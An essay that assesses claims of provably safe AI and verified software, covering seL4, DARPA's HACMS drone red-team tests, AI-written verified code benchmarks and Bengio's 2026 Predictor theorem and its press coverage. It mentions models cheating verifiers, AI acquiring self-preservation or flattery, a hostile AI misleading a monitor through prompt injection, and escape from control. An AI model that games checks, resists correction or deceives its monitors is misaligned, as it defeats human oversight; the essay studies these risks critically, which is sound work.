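Suppose a heater warms a tank of water by at most 10 degrees an hour, and the water starts somewhere between 20 and 30 degrees. After two hours it is at most 50 degrees. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing the exact starting temperature, but it does require knowing that it was no higher than 30. If the water started at 35 degrees, it could reach 55. Ammann is right that the data need not be complete, and Dickson is right that the guarantee depends on them. The framework includes this concession in a footnote. Even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that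 also depends on facts about human cells.

As a safeguard, Ammann proposes monitoring for wrong predictions, with a cautious fallback like the warehouse robot's. This would work for the tank if the thermometer is reliable, because the water takes hours to warm up. Monitoring helps less when harm is the first sign that the model is wrong.

### Proving a DNA sequence safe

This problem is most serious in biology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects to proposals such as proving DNA sequences safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give one such proposal as an example, a system that would reject sequences that could help somebody make pathogens or toxic chemicals and accept those good for human health. Its world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease.

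How hard it is to prove a DNA synthesiser safe depends on the specification. Engineers could probably prove that its software makes only sequences from an approved list, or that it never makes one from a list of known pathogens, because both proofs are about comparing strings of letters. But the approved list would stop researchers from making anything new, and the list of pathogens would miss a new pathogen. There are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, different sequences of just 100 letters, so nobody can sort them all in advance. The specification people want is "this sequence will not harm anyone", and proving that requires a correct theory of what any sequence might do in any human body.

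A participant in the discussion with Omohundro compared this to a problem in software. A programmer may prove that a program does what it should, but not that its harmless-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because that proof would need the code of every system the program might contact. The participant added that biology is far murkier than software, which at least has code that somebody could read.

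Omohundro's main reply to such objections is that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. That works for the synthesiser but not for the human body, which nobody designed. Ammann's method would reject every sequence whose risk the model can't bound, which with present knowledge would probably include most new ones. On this example the critics have the better argument, unless "safe" means only that a sequence is not on the list.

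### How soon, and for how long

Dickson doubts that strong guarantees will come soon, and expects that at best they will cover short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if a simple, trusted controller stands by while a powerful AI controls the machine. The verifier only has to show that the trusted controller could still take over safely after the next step or two, and then it checks again. This would suit the warehouse robot, which can stop within two seconds. But a proof about the next two steps is not much use for a virus or a leaked password, because nobody can recall them.

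On timing, Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Programs that AI models write and verify themselves now provide some evidence on part of that prediction.

### Verified code written by AI

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested nine language models from several companies. They use "vericoding" to mean having an AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which the AI works from a description in ordinary language. They reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust (with a verification tool called Verus) and 27% in Lean.

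These rates are the share of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved. The best single model solved a smaller share.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Rust with Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

The paper's abstract also reports that success at a related task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 68% is for a single model, but the 96% is for all the models combined. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a big improvement.

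A success means the verifier accepted the program and the researchers' software found no sign of cheating, such as a command that tells the verifier to skip a step. Each model usually had five attempts. Most tasks required a single function, and the typical solution was under 100 lines. The models received the specification ready-made, so the rates don't measure whether an AI can work out what people want.

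Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solved tasks by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of the sample, then, the models had proved something other than what the task was meant to require. The researchers note that these are still valid tasks, though different from the intended ones.

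The Lean figure is already out of date. For *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these in the original study. Its successor, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6% under nearly the same conditions, with five attempts and step-by-step reasoning switched off. Yao then switched reasoning on and gave the model a memory of its earlier attempts and a way to search Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, it solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty.

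Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model better working conditions. The ten-call version also cost only about 15 cents per task at list prices. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon prove things about programs much faster than people can, and these results support that prediction for small programs with a ready-made specification. Yao chose the tasks with the better specifications and left out several groups, so the 95% rate does not apply to all the Lean tasks in the benchmark.

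Researchers have since moved on to harder tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which a model must repair incomplete proofs inside an existing project without changing the specification. *Vero* (2026) examines whether AI agents can build whole collections of verified code. In CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, the model must also write the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examines CLEVER's scoring method and concludes that it hides part of what current systems can do, which means that low scores can mislead as well as high ones.

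None of these benchmarks involves a physical device. The plans accompanying this research include a larger product, the "first ever formally verified messaging app". Its developers will have to explain which part of the app the proofs cover, since the libcrux bug that affected Signal was in code that no proof covered. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say that a secure messaging system has to protect password resets and the move to a new phone. If the proofs cover only the encryption, "formally verified app" will be a case of widened scope.

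### Would the proofs be worth having?

A person can doubt that anyone will ever prove an AI safe and still want more formal verification. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, and that no criticism so far has shown otherwise. She argues that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least requires people to write them down. A regulator could then challenge a single assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people can reuse a specification and the tools to check it for the next AI system, at a lower cost.

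Bridges are their example of what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, although nobody proved that those bridges could not fall down. This supports Ammann's modest claim that explicit, imperfect models can prevent many accidents. It gives weaker support to Tegmark and Omohundro, because their argument started from an adversary that searches for whatever the engineers left out, and a river does not do that.

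One participant in the online discussion asked Omohundro whether he believed he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro answered that he was concentrating on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. The participant agreed that this could be useful alongside other safety work, but warned that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure underground or in space. Omohundro called this "potentially huge". His design for lasting safety requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that exists will be the most dangerous. So even if all the proofs succeeded, they would protect humanity only if every country and company adopted the hardware.

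### Do "provable" and "guaranteed" mislead?

Dickson writes that the claims would be "much more reasonable" if researchers promised only rough estimates of failure rates, but he thinks most of them believe they can guarantee failure rates of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world. Ammann calls this a false choice. Some proofs give a yes or no answer, and others give a reliable upper limit, for example that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A third type shows that an estimate would become correct if the computer ran for long enough.

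Dickson's description fits Tegmark's talk, in which harm is meant to be impossible, but not the framework, which explicitly allows for risk and for uncertainty about the world. Still, Ammann's third type partly supports Dickson's complaint, because she acknowledges that nobody can trust the figure such a method produces at any given moment. Most people would call that figure an estimate and wouldn't expect it to be labelled "guaranteed safe".

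Ammann and Dickson agree that each of these proofs is about a model. They disagree about how good the models can become and how much the name matters. Dietterich's suggestion to add "modulo assumptions" would settle the disagreement about the name, but not the one about how good the models can become.

In the discussion, Omohundro himself accurately described the aim as designing systems so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria". This description is hardly longer than Tegmark's sentence about the laws of physics, and anyone who reads it knows to ask which adversaries and which criteria.

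## Government documents that cite mathematical guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require makers of AI hardware to prove it is safe. Governments already pay for proofs about ordinary software and recommend them to industry. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, was correct. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, later put seL4 into a drone and a helicopter. Newspapers described the drone as "hack-proof". In 2024, the White House recommended formal methods to the whole software industry.

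### What the researchers proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so nothing can protect the computer from a bug in it. A microkernel contains only the functions that need this control and leaves everything else, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is specific to a type of processor.

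*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does, the executable specification describes how, and the C code is the program itself. For instance, when the kernel decides which program runs next, the abstract specification allows it to choose any program that is ready. The executable specification requires it to take the next one in line from those with the highest priority, and the C code does this with linked lists and pointers.

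They proved that each level "refines" the one above, which means that it never does anything the higher level forbids. To do this, they defined a relation $R$ that matches states of the lower level with states of the higher one. They then showed that whenever $R(\sigma, s)$ holds and the lower level can move from $s$ to $s'$, the higher level can move from $\sigma$ to some $\sigma'$ for which $R(\sigma', s')$ holds. If $M_A$, $M_E$ and $M_C$ are the three levels, then

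$$M_C \text{ refines } M_E \quad\text{and}\quad M_E \text{ refines } M_A, \quad\text{so}\quad M_C \text{ refines } M_A.$$

The proof makes no assumptions about what other programs on the computer do. Even if they are faulty or malicious, the kernel still follows its specification. It never crashes, it finishes every task a program gives it, and it never writes past the end of a block of memory, an error that attackers often use to get in.

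While proving that the C code follows the executable specification, the team found 160 bugs, only 16 of which also turned up in testing, early use or automated analysis. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools, while designing and writing the kernel took a little over two.

Klein and colleagues are unusually careful about what the seL4 proof establishes. Their abstract says, "We assume correctness of compiler, assembly code, hardware, and boot code." The body adds that the proof "does not mean that seL4 is secure for any purpose". They explain that "secure" would need its own definition and would depend on the whole system, including the people who use it. In their view, the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so an attacker or an inspector can concentrate on the assumptions and the specification. The original paper, by Klein, Elphinstone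 and colleagues (2009), has a similar list of assumptions, followed by "we prove everything else".

### The published list of assumptions

The developers have since extended the proofs to cover the machine code that runs on some processors, so nobody using those processors has to trust the compiler. They have also proved that, under the right settings, a program can't change another program's data without permission (integrity) or obtain its secret information (confidentiality).

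seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains what the proofs still take for granted, for technical readers who know nothing about formal verification. The table gives its main points, with an example of what could go wrong in each case.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | The kernel mixes up two programs' data when it switches between them |
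| The hardware works as modelled, and nobody has tampered with it | A cosmic ray changes a number in memory |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| No device misuses direct memory access, which bypasses the processor | A faulty network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak | A program works out a secret from how long an operation takes |

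The developers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The confidentiality proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. A slide by NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where much of the work took place, listed the same limit in its summary of the new theorem, along with the restriction that direct memory access must be off.

The guarantee also depends on how an engineer sets up the system. If the engineer gives one program permission to write to another's memory, the kernel will correctly allow it. According to seL4's overview of the proofs, not every property has been proved for every type of processor and configuration. People have found defects in unverified versions, including some that use several processor cores at once.

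The same overview gives evidence of how much the assumptions matter. The developers report that in more than 15 years, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. They have found small defects in every unverified category, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. These findings are self-reported, but they fit what Fonseca and colleagues found in the three verified systems they studied.

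The developers write that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because a short list is much easier to check than thousands of lines of code. That is true for an engineer who has the list. For everyone else, an earlier page by the same group, Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, gives a useful warning that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

### The drone and the Red Team

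DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and aimed to build vehicles that nobody could take over by hacking. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how it worked. All three authors had roles at DARPA, and Fisher was the programme's first manager.

Researchers called the Blue Teams rebuilt the vehicles' software. A Red Team of professional hackers then attacked it. The hackers could study the design documents and all the source code, which real attackers rarely can. But they were not allowed to touch the vehicles or attack their hardware, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues justify this by arguing that remote attacks are the ones that could hit many vehicles at once.

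At the start, the Red Team took over a small quadcopter in flight. They told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Over the next 16 months, the Blue Team replaced most of the software and proved three things about the new version:

- It is memory safe, so attacks that rely on misusing memory don't work.
- It drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
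- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The third guarantee applies only once the message arrives. Fisher and colleagues point out that someone with a radio jammer could block the operator's commands without contradicting the theorem. The Red Team tried for six weeks to hack the new version wirelessly and failed.

seL4 came in during the second phase. The researchers used it to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two partitions. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground. The other ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, with an unverified camera program. Engineers at Boeing did much the same with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

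This time the Red Team started with full control of the Linux partition and could run any program there. In one test they destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was in the air, and it kept flying normally. After six weeks they had not broken out of the partition on either aircraft. "It's consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check," Fisher told a reporter.

The test was worth doing because a successful attack would have exposed a false assumption. For example, the seL4 developers assume that no device misuses the ability to write directly to memory. The Linux system operated the camera and the WiFi hardware, so an inspector would want to know whether either device had this ability.

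### What the Red Team found at the end

Draper Laboratory, the non-profit engineering company that led the Red Team, described the team's results in *The Fracture Project* (2017). *The Fracture Project* credits the Blue Teams with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", and adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme.

Some of the problems were errors in the specifications. One aircraft left the area it was supposed to stay in. The Red Team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Koopman and colleagues later raised the same problem with Mobileye's formula.

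The first of these failures is worth comparing with Fisher and colleagues' report that researchers proved the helicopter's "geofencing" software correct. Geofencing is supposed to keep an aircraft inside a set area, and Fisher and colleagues write that people can rely on it to prevent bad behaviour. Draper does not identify the aircraft that broke out, so the two accounts may be about different machines. Even if it was the helicopter, the accounts don't conflict, because software can meet its specification when the specification fails to capture what "inside the area" means to the people on the ground.

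Other weaknesses concerned communications. Many aspects of communications security were ruled out of scope early in the programme, and Draper calls the resulting vulnerabilities unsurprising. The Red Team had also found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. Proving that a drone drops messages without valid credentials doesn't necessarily rule this out, because a recorded message can still carry them.

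A third group of weaknesses came from engineers who worked directly with the verification tools but misunderstood them. Draper writes that non-experts "may believe they are getting more security guarantees than are actually available" and build an insecure system as a result. Draper recommends helping non-experts check that a formal guarantee matches the security they want.

### "Hack-proof"

Press coverage of the drone began long before Draper's report. DARPA exhibited it at the Pentagon in May 2014, and Fisher told reporters that the software was "mathematically proven to be invulnerable to large classes of attack". She did not mention assumptions, but "large classes" at least makes clear that some attacks remain possible.

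Fox News' *DARPA unveils hack-proof drone* quotes Fisher's sentence in full. In the next sentence, the reporter calls the drone "invulnerable to cyber attack". The Washington Times (2014) also opened with a "hack-proof drone" and took its quotation from a military blog. Even AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, used the word in its headline, *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, although Fisher claims less in the article. She says the technology is meant to make such systems "not easily hackable" and that they are provably invulnerable to "large classes of attacks".

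Fisher was not always so careful. Fox also quotes her as saying, "We've replaced all the software with our high assurance software". DARPA now gives the figure as about 80,000 of 100,000 lines, which leaves about a fifth of the code unverified. A reader who knows this will ask what the unverified code does.

Two years later, the helicopter was the main example in Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016). The article is much more careful than its headline. It explains that the guarantee was about staying inside a partition, and it limits the word "unhackable" to "key parts" of the system. It also shows how a specification can be incomplete. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list and requires only that no number in the result be larger than the next. A program given 7, 3 and 5 could return 1 and 2 and still meet the requirement.

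Quanta also interviewed Jeannette Wing, then at Microsoft Research, who said of her field, "We're not claiming we're going to prove an entire system is correct," and called such claims ridiculous. Someone who read only the headline would think researchers had just confirmed such a claim.

Quanta's other qualification, that the key parts are unhackable "with existing technology", is less helpful because it implies that better technology might defeat the proof. No future technology can get around a theorem whose assumptions hold, but an attacker who finds a false assumption may need no new technology. It would have been more useful to list what the proof assumed.

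A contractor made the strongest claim. In August 2017, Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the aircraft team, told reporters that his company had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) printed this without qualification. Draper published its list of remaining vulnerabilities the following month. Cofer's claim would have been much closer to what the team had established if he had added "in the verified software, against remote attacks of the kinds we modelled".

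DARPA showed the quadcopter in public again in August 2021 at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, it "turned out to be unhackable, even by the pros". The article also reports that people could still break into the camera software and do anything they liked with it, so "unhackable" meant that they couldn't get from the camera to the flight controls. The quadcopter could not fly that day because safety regulations required DARPA to disable it.

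Gernot Heiser (2021), who co-authored the original seL4 proof, also celebrated, writing to the project's mailing list that seL4's "verified security enforcement defeated the hackers comprehensively". Readers of that list probably knew the assumptions, but anyone who forwarded the message would have passed on the claim without them.

### DARPA's own account

DARPA's leaders knew that the word "unhackable" was wrong. Popular Science's *How DARPA Is Prepping for the Next Cyberwar* reported that they repeatedly stressed that perfect security is impossible. The programme's original description, on DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems* page, was also careful. It defined "high assurance" as functionally correct and satisfying "appropriate safety and security properties", which means somebody has to choose those properties.

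DARPA now presents the work as one of its successes in a case study, *HACMS*. According to the case study, the researchers generated proofs "that the code was safe and secure". The proofs covered chosen properties, but the case study describes them as proofs of safety and security in general, as Cryspen's product page does.

DARPA also writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". This describes the scope correctly, since the guarantee covers escape from the partition and not the helicopter as a whole. But DARPA doesn't mention that the proof assumed correct hardware or that the test excluded physical access. It also leaves out the Red Team's final list of weaknesses, and says in the case study only that the exercises found weaknesses that engineers could fix before deployment.

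Some of the case study's wording appears to come from the press. It describes ordinary code as "written informally and evaluated based mainly on whether it works", exactly the words Quanta used in 2016. The case study is later than Quanta's article, since it mentions DEF CON. DARPA, which paid for the research, had adopted a journalist's simplified account of it. An official who checked a newspaper's claim against DARPA's account would find that the two agreed, partly because one had copied the other.

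DARPA's best-known line is that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked". This is an observation, not a theorem, and its value depends on how many people have tried, what they were allowed to do, and what counts as hacking. An aircraft that leaves its permitted area has failed in a way that matters, even if nobody broke into its computer. DARPA (2025) repeated the account of the helicopter test in an overview of its work on protecting military systems, so the account still reaches people who decide what the armed forces buy.

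### The White House report

In February 2024, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published "Back to the Building Blocks", a report mainly about memory safety. Many attacks work because a program reads or writes memory it should not, and some programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most such errors automatically. The report also recommends hardware with similar protections and, for errors that remain, formal methods.

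*White House* (2024), news coverage by Vumetric, reports the argument that formal methods can give developers "greater assurance" that whole classes of vulnerabilities are absent, including ones unrelated to memory. The claim is reasonable because "greater assurance" doesn't suggest certainty and "classes of vulnerabilities" is much narrower than "secure". The seL4 proof, for example, rules out several classes of error in the kernel's C code.

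ONCD's later summaries of the report are shorter and make stronger claims. In August 2024, ONCD's *Readout* (2024) of a workshop in Seattle described the report as being about "eliminating memory-safety vulnerabilities" through safer languages, safer chips and formal methods. In November, ONCD's *Readout* (2024) of a conference in Cambridge described it as being about "eliminating entire classes of vulnerabilities" by the same three means. The report described giving developers greater confidence that errors are absent, but both summaries describe eliminating the errors, and they differ on which ones.

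A minister who read either summary could not tell what the result depends on. It would be natural to assume that if a company uses formal methods, its product no longer has these errors. But a company can run its programs on seL4 and still have buffer overflows in every one of them, because the proof is about the kernel. The minister would need to know which code the developers verified and what they assumed about the rest. A sentence such as this would do:

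Formal proofs can rule out chosen classes of error in the code they cover, as long as the hardware and any unverified code behave as the developers assume.

ONCD was able to state limits of this kind, and did so for programming languages in its fact sheet on the report. There, ONCD (2024) writes that memory-safe languages "can eliminate most memory safety errors" and that they may not be feasible in some situations. It also calls measuring software quality one of the hardest open research problems. The fact sheet doesn't mention formal methods, so an official who relied on it would get good information about programming languages but none about proofs.

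Other official bodies have been more careful. In the abstract of *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software*, Paul Black of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, writes that the software community "can greatly improve cybersecurity" with the three methods. He promises an improvement but leaves room for failures.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn in a chapter on building software that formal methods "are not a silver bullet" and list four difficulties. The methods are hard to apply to existing code. Describing what a program should do can be as complicated as writing the program. Proofs take a lot of work and rare skill. Finally, models "may fail to capture important details", such as timing.

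This list is short and needs no mathematics. Three of its points are about cost, which an official may notice first. The last is about what a finished proof is worth, and it applies to the seL4 confidentiality proof, which the developers say does not cover timing. An official who had read the list would at least know to ask what the model omits.

### Requiring a proof by contract or law

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would begin to demand proofs of correctness when they buy software. Companies would then learn to produce them and could use the same skills for civilian products such as insulin pumps. If that happened, the conditions on the proofs would matter even more, because agencies could enforce only what their contracts described.

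Suppose a ministry orders a drone and requires "a machine-checked proof of correctness". A supplier could comply with a proof about one small component, or with a specification too weak to be useful. The ministry would have to state which property the proof must establish and which parts of the drone it must cover. It would also have to decide who checks the assumptions after delivery, when somebody replaces the camera or changes the settings. The seL4 developers' list could serve as an appendix to such a contract with almost no changes.

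Lawmakers have considered standards for AI that don't require a proof. An earlier version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill about the most expensive AI models, would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. Legislators weakened this to "reasonable care" before they passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of high-risk systems until the remaining risk is judged acceptable.

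Under "reasonable assurance", a developer needs evidence that justifies confidence in the AI model. Under "reasonable care", the developer has to behave as a sensible company would, and might comply even if the AI model later causes harm. A proof could count as evidence under either standard, but if it is a theorem about a model of the world, a regulator would still need to ask whether that model matches reality, just as Draper's hackers asked whether the real ground vehicle slowed down as quickly as the modeled one.

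## Two theorems of 2026 and how they were reported

Nobody can yet test a proof about Scientist AI against the real system, as Draper's hackers could with a vehicle, because LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, is still developing it. In July 2026, a team led by LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, published a theorem about the chance that training makes the system dangerous. Bengio is a pioneer of modern AI and the world's most cited living scientist.

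Other mathematical results seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In June, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of rules can protect an AI from every malicious request. In October, Ukrainian news sites reported that scientists had proved that safe AI is impossible.

### An AI that only predicts

Chatbots first learn to imitate human writing and then get rewards for answers that people like. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that either step can give an AI goals that nobody intended. It might pick up a human drive such as self-preservation, or learn to flatter people.

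They propose a "Predictor" that receives a question, such as whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and returns a probability, such as 80%. The ideal answer is the probability that follows from the training data and some starting assumptions by the rules of Bayesian statistics.

The developers would label claims as claims, so the training data would contain "a website claimed that the drug works" instead of "the drug works". The Predictor then has to explain why people say things rather than repeat them. The developers would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after somebody acts on an answer. If they did, it might learn to earn reward by forecasting a bank's collapse, because frightened customers would withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

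Before releasing an answer, separate software uses the Predictor to estimate how much that answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the software withholds the answer. This guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates, so the main worry is that the Predictor will repeatedly underestimate harm.

### The bound

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm by more than a limit that the designers set. A neural network starts training with random settings. Bengio and colleagues consider all the Predictors that could result from random settings and sort them into bands by their "loss", which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They prove that at every step of training

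$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

The proof takes only a few lines. In each band $B$, the share of dangerous Predictors starts at $R_{\text{shell}}$ or less, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed the highest value in any of them:

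$$\sum_B P(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,P(B) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B P(B) \;=\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose one Predictor in 10 million is dangerous in the worst band before training. The table shows what the theorem then guarantees for different values of $C_{\text{bad}}$. All the numbers are invented.

| $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Highest possible chance of a dangerous Predictor |
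|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 |
| 10 million | 1 (no guarantee at all) |

The true chance may be far below these limits. But a company that knew only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ was a million or less could not rule out a 10% chance of ending up with a dangerous system.

Lowering the limit on acceptable risk doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee, because more Predictors then count as dangerous, which may raise $R_{\text{shell}}$.

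### What supports the two numbers

Bengio and colleagues measure neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$, and they write that neither is "directly computable in practice". They argue that both are small. The theorem follows by simple algebra once training has some limit $C_{\text{bad}}$, so the case for safety depends almost entirely on these arguments.

Their argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

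They call this figure illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence. But assuming independence changes the figure enormously. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand has a single flaw, such as failing to recognise harm that builds up slowly, and that this flaw causes all 10,000 errors. The share is then at least one in a thousand. Mobileye's argument about its sensors had the same weakness.

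An appendix supports the argument with geometry. Suppose Predictors in a band can differ from the ideal in $d$ independent directions, $m$ of which matter for the harm. If errors point in all directions equally, an average share $p = m/d$ of a Predictor's squared error falls on the harmful directions. The proportion of Predictors for which that share reaches some higher value $v$ is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right)\right].$$

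With 10,000 directions, of which 100 are harmful, the average share is 1%. If a Predictor needs a share of 10% to be dangerous, fewer than one in $10^{313}$ qualify. But if real networks tend to err in the harmful directions, so that 10% is already typical, dangerous Predictors are no longer rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but have no data on which directions real networks tend to err in.

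For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that nothing in training rewards harm, so training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors. It could still do so indirectly if some feature that correlates with accuracy also correlates with danger. They suggest testing whether the information available during training helps predict which networks are dangerous. If it does, $C_{\text{bad}}$ may be large.

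Tests can't establish that these numbers are small enough, though they could reveal that they are too large. If researchers found many dangerous Predictors in one band, a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny would be wrong. If they drew 3,000 at random from a band and found none, they could conclude only that the dangerous share is probably below about one in a thousand, which is far weaker than a bound of one in 10 million. Drawing that sample would also be hard, because networks with random settings almost never predict well and so would rarely fall in the low-loss bands where successful training ends.

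The safety argument also requires that even the ideal Predictor stay within the risk limit over its whole period of use. The guardrail checks one answer at a time. If each answer multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01 and these effects compounded over 1,000 answers, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold, from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues write that designers have to check or assume that this doesn't happen.

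### What the theorem does not cover

The paper has a section on what it does not establish. The table gives the main exclusions with invented examples and shows which ones LawZero mentioned when it announced the paper.

| Not covered | Example | In LawZero's press release? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal plans a fraud with the help of honest predictions | Yes |
| Honest mistakes | Too little computing time leads to a wrong estimate of a drug's side effects | Yes, as "one-off honest mistakes" |
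| Agents built on the Predictor | A program trades shares on the basis of its forecasts | Yes |
| Hostile questions and prompt injection | A document contains hidden instructions to the AI | No |
| Hazards that the data don't reveal | Nobody has recorded that a new chemical is toxic | No |
| Slanted data or starting assumptions | The developers' choice of data makes a harmful conclusion look reasonable | No |
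| Several Predictors together | Two banks' systems react to each other's forecasts | No |

In the theorem, "dangerous" depends on the ideal Predictor's probability of harm, not on whether harm occurs. If nothing in the data suggests that the toxic chemical is harmful, the ideal Predictor won't expect harm from recommending it, so a Predictor that recommends it doesn't count as dangerous. The guarantee is relative to a model, as in the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues.

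Designers also have to choose the right harm to guard against. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and don't resolve it. They also don't fully solve the problem of an AI that knows something its answers don't reveal.

### From the abstract to the press release

The abstract is accurate and makes the result conditional on "assumptions on the training dynamics and on the argued sparsity of dangerous Predictors". The word "argued" is easy to overlook, but it means nobody has proved that dangerous Predictors are rare.

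LawZero (2026) announced the paper on 2 July. In the release's summary line, it promises the "mathematical case" for an AI that "predicts the truth". The first phrase is fair, but the second is too strong because even an ideal Predictor can be wrong if its data are poor. The paper uses the word "honest" for this reason and explains that an honest prediction may be mistaken.

Further down, LawZero writes that "under clearly stated conditions" the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small", but doesn't say what those conditions are. The abstract describes the chance only as "small", and the theorem doesn't establish even that without values for $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$.

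The quotations go further. Bengio says that such an AI "observes and analyzes rather than having hidden drives", but the theorem at best makes dangerous hidden goals unlikely. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. But a monitor has to read what another AI writes, and a hostile AI might write text designed to mislead it. The theorem doesn't cover hostile questions or prompt injection. The release leaves out this exclusion, the one a buyer of such a monitor would most need to know about. LawZero may have worked from an earlier version of the paper, since the version that lists the exclusions is dated 14 July.

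Near the end, after both quotations, LawZero describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee" and then lists three of the exclusions. Neither Intel's release about self-driving cars nor Amazon's announcements contained such a direct warning. LawZero's warning would have been more useful next to the phrase "extremely small", because a journalist in a hurry may stop reading after the quotations.

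### News reports and a later interview

Digital Journal published *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) the day after the release. The article's summary line describes a "formal safety case" for an AI "built to watch, judge, and block" other models. "Safety case" is a better term than "proof", but "built" is premature.

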